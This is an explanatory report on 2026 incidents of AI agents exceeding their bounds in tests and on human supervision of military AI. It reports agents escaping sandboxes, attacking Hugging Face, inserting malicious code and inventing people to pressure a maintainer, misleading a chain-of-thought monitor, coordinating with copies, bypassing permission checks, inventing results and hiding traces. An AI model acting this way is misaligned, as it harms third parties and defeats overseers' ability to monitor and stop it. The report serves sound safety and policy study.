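Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with reasoning biased towards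 whatever lets the model continue.

The company then ran its current safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block an action as it happens | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for Claude Code's more autonomous mode | Would have blocked two |
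| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The monitors in the last row missed the worst case because Mythos 5's reasoning, which they could read, misled them into concluding that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed. Filters that judged the model's actions did better, probably because publishing malicious software is incriminating whatever the explanation.

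Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a smaller incident during ordinary work at Anthropic. An employee's agent started several helper agents with outdated instructions, which bypassed permission checks. One helper deleted other jobs, probably by accident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

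Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. The figure may overstate how readily the model does this on its own initiative, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

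As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also exceeded their instructions in runs where the prompt was correct. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general network security, not a monitor designed for the test, detected unusual traffic, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

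AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and then resumed most of the work.

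*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. When an agent's record grows too long, software condenses it into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

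With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. A section telling it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause harm. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong therefore poorly predict what it will do ten hours into a difficult task.

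### METR's count across companies

According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 assessment had already described 44 similar incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included agents breaking out of sandboxes, gaining extra permissions, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks.

For the same assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months.

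The count of 44 shows that misbehaviour occurred at more than one company and in more than one test. Like a count of detected misuse, it can't show how common the behaviour was. It may also be incomplete, because companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant to its conclusions.

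### Ordinary failures and harder ones

Some of these failures would have been just as serious with less capable agents, had those agents tried the same things. An open connection is open to any agent, and an alarm that staff set aside is no use however clever the intruder. The organisations' mistakes were mostly of this kind:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
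| Safeguards from public products | Off | Off | Off |
| How it found out | An internal alert and an exchange with Hugging Face | A search of old transcripts | A network security alert |
| Delay after the agents' actions began | About ten days | Up to seven months | About three days |

Other failures happened because the agents were capable. OpenAI had a barrier between its agents and the internet, but the agents got through it using a previously unknown flaw. Mythos 5 argued well enough to convince an AI monitor. AISI's old decision about internet access became a bad one as models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues had the staff, the access and a well-designed experiment, but they had to leave the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, out of much of their analysis because it recognised simulations so often that they could not trust the results.

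Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would have taken them in a real one.

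Ordinary failures explain most of these incidents, so they are weaker evidence that oversight fails as AI grows more capable than the headlines suggested. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the public record contains only departures that someone noticed and disclosed. It has almost no examples of similar agents that stayed within bounds, so we cannot use it to tell which conditions cause departures. The harder failures still deserve more weight than their number suggests, because a company can fix an open connection in an afternoon, but nobody yet has a dependable fix for a monitor that treats whatever it reads as true.

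### A warning about alignment or about security

Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as signs of an alignment crisis. Agents wrote in their reasoning that an attack was wrong but joined it anyway. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

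Many security practitioners see the OpenAI/HuggingFace incident as a more familiar kind of failure, in which a company gave powerful software a route to the internet, did not watch it closely and brushed aside warnings. They think the remedy is to take precautions that security teams have known about for decades. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, accepts that AI is making real advances in hacking but urges his colleagues to keep the incident in perspective.

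Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they deny that controlling agents is a solved problem. They argue that control will keep up with improving agents only with investment in new methods, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that make companies use those tools. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

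Kapoor and Narayanan disagree most sharply with safety researchers over where extra money and effort should go. They expect more from control than from alignment. They find it somewhat reassuring that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and that the public learned of the incidents before they could do serious harm. That reassurance depends on detection, but OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after its victim had announced it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with capability.

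The security side explains the July incidents better. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation solves much less of the problem outside testing, because many agents need the internet to do their jobs. Companies running these agents have to rely on narrow permissions, live monitoring and the model's own behaviour. AISI (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm however a model behaves. AISI also studies alignment because people increasingly leave models to work unsupervised.

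Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with plans to change its containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and that in August it was still pausing some model work, which delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### What the incidents imply for misuse

No bad actor took part in these incidents, so we can only infer what they mean for misuse. Agents found exposed credentials, broke into a well-known technology company, divided work among hundreds of copies and invented people to deceive a stranger. A criminal would find all of these abilities useful and could direct agents to attack on purpose. Some hackers already direct agents in deliberate campaigns.

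A criminal would find it hard to repeat the Hugging Face attack because the model that led it was never public, the agents were allowed to do an unusually large amount of reasoning, and the filters on OpenAI's products were off. AISI also says that it tested models in a form nobody can buy, and that it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Such attacks would become easier if open-weight models reached the same level of capability.

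An outsider might also be able to exploit agents' readiness to follow one another, by posting instructions where other people's agents would look. At OpenAI, most agents that found the message board soon joined the attack, and at AISI, later agents used instructions that an earlier one had left in public. None of the incidents tested whether an outsider could recruit agents this way, and an agent might be more suspicious of a stranger's message than of one from a copy of itself.

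If a criminal ran AI agents on his own computers, no AI company would have transcripts or alerts to check, and only the victim could notice the attack. Hugging Face noticed and had cancelled the stolen credentials before OpenAI asked. A small business without a security team might not have noticed.

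## Experiments on people supervising military AI

Unlike the stolen credentials that Hugging Face could cancel, a missile strike on the wrong building can't be undone. The usual safeguard against losing control of a weapon is therefore to have a person approve each attack. That person may notice something the system has missed, such as a school next to the target, and the army can hold them responsible. But approval adds little unless the person understands why the system recommends the target, has time to question the recommendation and is free to refuse.

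Much military AI only gives advice. A decision-support system analyses intelligence and suggests targets or plans, and a person decides what to do. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume they preserve human judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that AI takes over some of the judgement even when it does not replace the person. For example, an officer may choose freely among ten suggested targets without knowing why the system left out others.

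A person supervising a military AI may accept its bad advice because of automation bias or reject its good advice because of algorithm aversion.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the person then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

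People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. This rose to 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know just enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

However, the curve mixes people who sensibly corrected themselves with people whom the AI misled, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so they had good reason to listen to almost any advice.

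In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%.

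West Point's teaching about AI may have helped the cadets, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public did, and the release of ChatGPT in between had given many people experience of AI mistakes. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% of practice answers right. The estimates adjust for practice scores and for background in AI, but probably not for everything that distinguishes an army cadet from a student in another country.

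The paper probably overstates distrust when it reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, a rate that would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and a cadet who kept a correct answer was not rejecting advice.

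### Deciding whether to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real military work. According to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Co-author Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system.

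This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, and an officer can trust both too much. If officers approved 95% of strikes suggested by colleagues and 85% of those suggested by AI, they would be averse to the AI but still approve most of its suggestions. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

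In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to click on the stranger if they would shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI system adds to objects on a screen, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

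The trainees had heard beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result shows how aversion can lead to deaths. In one set of clips, trainees made more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and a correct label did not measurably help them.

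Civilian research is less reassuring. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that were passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

How easily people could check the advice may explain the difference. The cadets could look at a wing and the trainees at a hand. An officer given a name that software has drawn from thousands of phone records has nothing comparable to look at, so these experiments may underestimate automation bias in that kind of work.

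### Whether accuracy helps the supervisor

A more accurate system gives its supervisor less practice at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research which found that people check an automated system less as it fails less often, and get worse at spotting a rare signal the longer they watch for it.

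A simple formula separates the supervisor's performance from the final result:

wrong recommendations approved = V × e × m

V is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong and m is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer misses. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. The other figures here are also invented:

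| | Human analysts | AI system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations per year (V) | 100 | 18,250 |
| Share that are wrong (e) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations per year | 5 | about 18 |
| Share of these the reviewer misses (m) | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations approved per year | 2 | about 15 |

The AI system is 50 times as accurate, but it makes more than 180 times as many recommendations, so total errors rise. A reviewer who handles all 50 a day would encounter one error every 20 days on average, and would have about a 61% chance of encountering none in any ten days. He would have less than ten minutes for each recommendation in an eight-hour day. Even if he stayed as alert as before and missed only 40% of the errors, about seven a year would get through.

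The increase in the number of targets therefore does more harm here than the reviewer's loss of alertness. If the army used the AI system for only the original 100 targets, even a reviewer who missed 80% of errors would approve a wrong target about once every 12 years. Greater accuracy can make supervision worse and still make each decision safer, because even a reviewer who misses every error approves only as many wrong targets as the system proposes. The benefit disappears when an army uses the system to attack many more targets.

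Shereshevsky's own concern is broader, because it applies even when every recommendation is correct. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and AI could remove that limit. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says nobody yet knows whether armies would destroy less without these systems.

### Language models in simulated crises

Governments might also ask AI what to do in a crisis. Researchers study what it could recommend by having language models play national leaders in wargames.

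An early study by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the models responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

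Newer models were much readier to use nuclear weapons in a study by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
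|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because it chose a lower level and a rule that simulates accidents raised that choice to the maximum. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect, since GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model made a concession, even when losing.

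*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found different results. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Models chose to use or threaten to use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

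GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

of games. The remaining difference probably comes from the situations. Jensen's models answered a single question, while Payne's faced an opponent that kept escalating and a game that one side had to win.

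League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that changing the instructions could matter more than changing the weapons. Their AI players avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and avoided it again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they can't tell whether escalation comes mainly from the objective or from the models' training.

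Language affects the results too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

There is little evidence on whether models are more aggressive than people. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Both cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. That study used older models and gave them no nuclear options. Human wargames are also an imperfect guide to how real leaders behave. League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait.

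All these studies used general-purpose models that weren't built to advise a government. A military version with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave better or worse, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each one separately. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results may not apply to the models governments would choose now.

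The models' inconsistency may matter more to a supervisor than their average aggression. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of Jensen's escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 42% of these questions. An officer who asked once would see one answer with a tidy rationale and no sign that the next run might recommend the opposite. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

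Models can distort a wargame even if they don't advise anyone directly. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a model both plays a country and decides what happens next, its words determine what the country tries and whether the attempt works. He argues such games should not inform military plans without a safety case that outsiders can audit, but he supports using them to find weaknesses in AI advisers.

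### Helping people judge better

Giving people more information about a recommendation is the best-tested improvement. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky reports that, given more detail, people trusted the system as much as they trusted human officers. Greater trust helps when the system is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could make an officer more likely to approve it.

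According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective explanations make users think critically and check the advice themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a targeting screen could show the original photograph and its date beside the recommendation, so that the officer can see that the picture is three weeks old.

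Users also need to know how well the system has been tested. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group from the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but only an experiment that trains some people and not others could establish that.

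Supervisors who rarely see an error might benefit from artificial ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents for civilian work, found that participants caught hidden defects more often just after the agent had visibly failed. The advantage shrank if the agent produced a single correct result before the next defect, so an occasional reminder would probably not be enough. An army could plant known errors among the recommendations, much as airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If one recommendation in 50 were a planted error, the reviewer in the earlier example would see an error about once a day instead of once every 20 days. The army could also estimate m by counting how many planted errors he missed. It would need a reliable way to stop anyone from acting on a planted target.

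Software could ask a language model the same question several times and show the officer all the answers. This would take little effort and would expose much of the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, but they did not test whether seeing several answers would lead people to better decisions.

Better screens don't make staff freer to reject a recommendation. Participants in these experiments could do so without angering a commander or leaving troops exposed, and no real person died if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues add that a military might instruct staff, in its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would approve bad recommendations even without automation bias.

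## What wars and military accidents show

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen. The crews had learned in training to trust the Patriot's software. The system dated from the 1980s and its software followed fixed rules, so people can lose control of a weapon without any advanced AI.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

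A Patriot battery tracks objects on radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and can fire missiles at those it classes as threats. On 23 March 2003, a battery classed a British Tornado jet, returning to its base in Kuwait, as a radar-homing missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The crew could not see the full air picture because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms.

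On 2 April the system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018). The software falsely detected a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

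The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited a heavy missile attack. The crews in Iraq instead faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. They shot down about one in 20,000 of those flights, which sounds close to perfect. But with so few enemy missiles in the sky, the friendly share of everything they engaged was

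2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

The same base-rate problem causes many false alarms in fraud monitoring, but a false alarm here could kill someone within a minute.

Switching the automation off would also have been risky, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to calculate each interception. The board judged that the Patriots had probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles. The mistake was to use settings meant for a barrage of missiles when many friendly aircraft were in the air.

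### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

There is little evidence for the common belief that the Libyan case was the first time a machine decided by itself to kill. In March 2021, a panel of United Nations experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters a year earlier with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel said these systems could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody. The manufacturer later said that an operator has to approve each attack. Wreckage alone would not show which mode a drone was in, so outsiders do not know whether a person reviewed these attacks or how long they had to do so.

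The evidence from Ukraine is better. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and engineers have responded with software that finishes an attack after the link fails. The pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and locks on to it, and the software steers the last stretch. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If attempts are independent, the average number of drones needed per hit is

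1 / hit rate

so an army that used to need between five and ten drones now needs fewer than two. Estimates like these depend heavily on Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to praise the drones, but the technology itself is well documented.

In such an attack, a person still picks the target and can change their mind until the drone locks on. After that, if the link is dead, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian walks into view. Weapons that also choose the target are rarer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Those activists want such weapons banned, so they have little reason to understate how common they are.

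In Gaza, the main dispute is about software that recommends people to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew from checking a sample by hand that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

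At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been wrong. In 20 seconds, an officer can notice a woman's name on a list of men, but can't find out why a man's phone records look suspicious.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Six officers who broadly agree are substantial evidence, but readers cannot check who they are or how typical their experience was. Their account can be reconciled with *Black Box Warfare*, an experiment in which Israeli personnel tended to distrust an algorithm's advice, because the officers described a policy. They said the army had given sweeping approval to use the lists and did not require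 them to examine the reasons behind each name. The participants in the experiment had no such instructions.

### American operations

The US military has used image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, to find possible targets. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the command responsible for the Middle East, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said a person checked the results at every step, but gave no figure for how long the checks took. She also said that software her command had tested for recommending the order of attack or the best weapon often did worse than people.

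Speed is one of the main attractions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises. A targeting team of about 20 people did work comparable to that of some 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour. If the team shared those decisions equally, with one person on each, the time available would be

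20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds

per decision. That is an exercise goal and not a record of a real operation. It also includes decisions to reject a target, which can be quick. It is still about as long as the Tornado's attackers had.

General-purpose models arrived soon afterwards. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a federal court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links Claude to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, based on media reports that Anthropic put before the court. The reports don't reveal what Claude contributed or who checked it, so the raid is evidence that the military relies on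 such models, but hardly any evidence of how well it supervises them.

In most of these cases, speed and volume strained human review. That supports part of the claim that oversight weakens as AI improves. The cases give much less support to the idea that supervisors fail because a model is too clever for them to understand, since the Patriot's rules, for example, were simple enough to write down.

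### Three openings for misuse

An enemy might capture or deceive a system. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and said its specialists had taken it over in flight, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Much simpler tricks can also deceive a system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach, undetected, a camera system trained to recognise people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a tree, and the system detected none of them. The system was an early one and the Marines had time to experiment, though a real enemy would too.

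Protecting a weapon from hijacking can mean giving up some control over it. A drone that accepts orders by radio lets its owner cancel an attack, but it also gives an enemy a channel to jam or hijack. If the drone ignores the radio after locking on to a target, the enemy can no longer interfere through that channel, and the owner can no longer use it to cancel the attack. An army under heavy jamming has good reason to accept this loss of control, which is one way weapons become harder to stop without anyone intending it.

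The spread of weapons to armed groups is better documented, though mostly for simple weapons. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq and wounded two French soldiers. The group later dropped small explosives from shop-bought drones in the battle for Mosul. The Kargu-2 reached Libya despite an arms embargo. Software is even easier to pass on than hardware, and the group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software kept its simulation tools after Anthropic banned it. None of these cases involved a weapon known to have chosen its own target. They suggest that armed groups adopt cheap technology within a few years of it reaching the market, even when there are embargoes.

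A state can also use AI to break its own rules or act against its own people. Human Rights Watch reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) on a police system in Xinjiang that combined data on residents and flagged some for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using unusually large amounts of electricity. Its researchers had reverse-engineered a copy of the police app, so the evidence for what the app did is strong. In a more recent example, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the Malian surveillance platform at the builder's request.

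*Losing Humanity* warned in 2012 that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not have to fear his soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Giving the owner better control would not reduce this danger, because the owner is the one misusing the system. The same applies to *Lavender*'s further allegation that the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If the account is right, commanders set that number, and perfectly reliable software would have carried out the strikes more efficiently.

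### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, nor does it require a person to approve each shot. Judgment can mean deciding beforehand where, when, why and how to use the weapon.

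A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. There is a reasonable case for this, since a minute may be plenty of time to decide about an incoming missile but far too little to decide whether a man at home is a militant. But the phrase sets no minimum time or number of reviewers, so an outsider would struggle to prove that anyone had breached it.

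Other parts are more demanding. Testers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from its operator. A weapon that changes through machine learning must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this for an urgent military need. Congress must now be told of any waiver.

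For the cases above, the directive's gaps matter more than its waiver. A drone whose pilot has picked the target counts as semi-autonomous and generally doesn't need the senior review. Some supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attack, as the Patriot was doing, generally don't need it either. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, or software that isn't part of a weapon, such as a program that only recommends names. It is also department policy, not law, so a future secretary could rewrite it but would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

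### The United Nations talks

Many governments want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva that November.

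The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
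| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. Other reports give the same outcome. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

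Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Brazil's ambassador told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

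A binding protocol would have bound only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not have joined. The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Rules using that definition could leave out both Lavender, where an officer approved each name, and the Ukrainian drones whose pilots choose the target. Such rules could still matter for later weapons, and a widely supported treaty can put pressure even on states that don't join.

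### Who should control a military model

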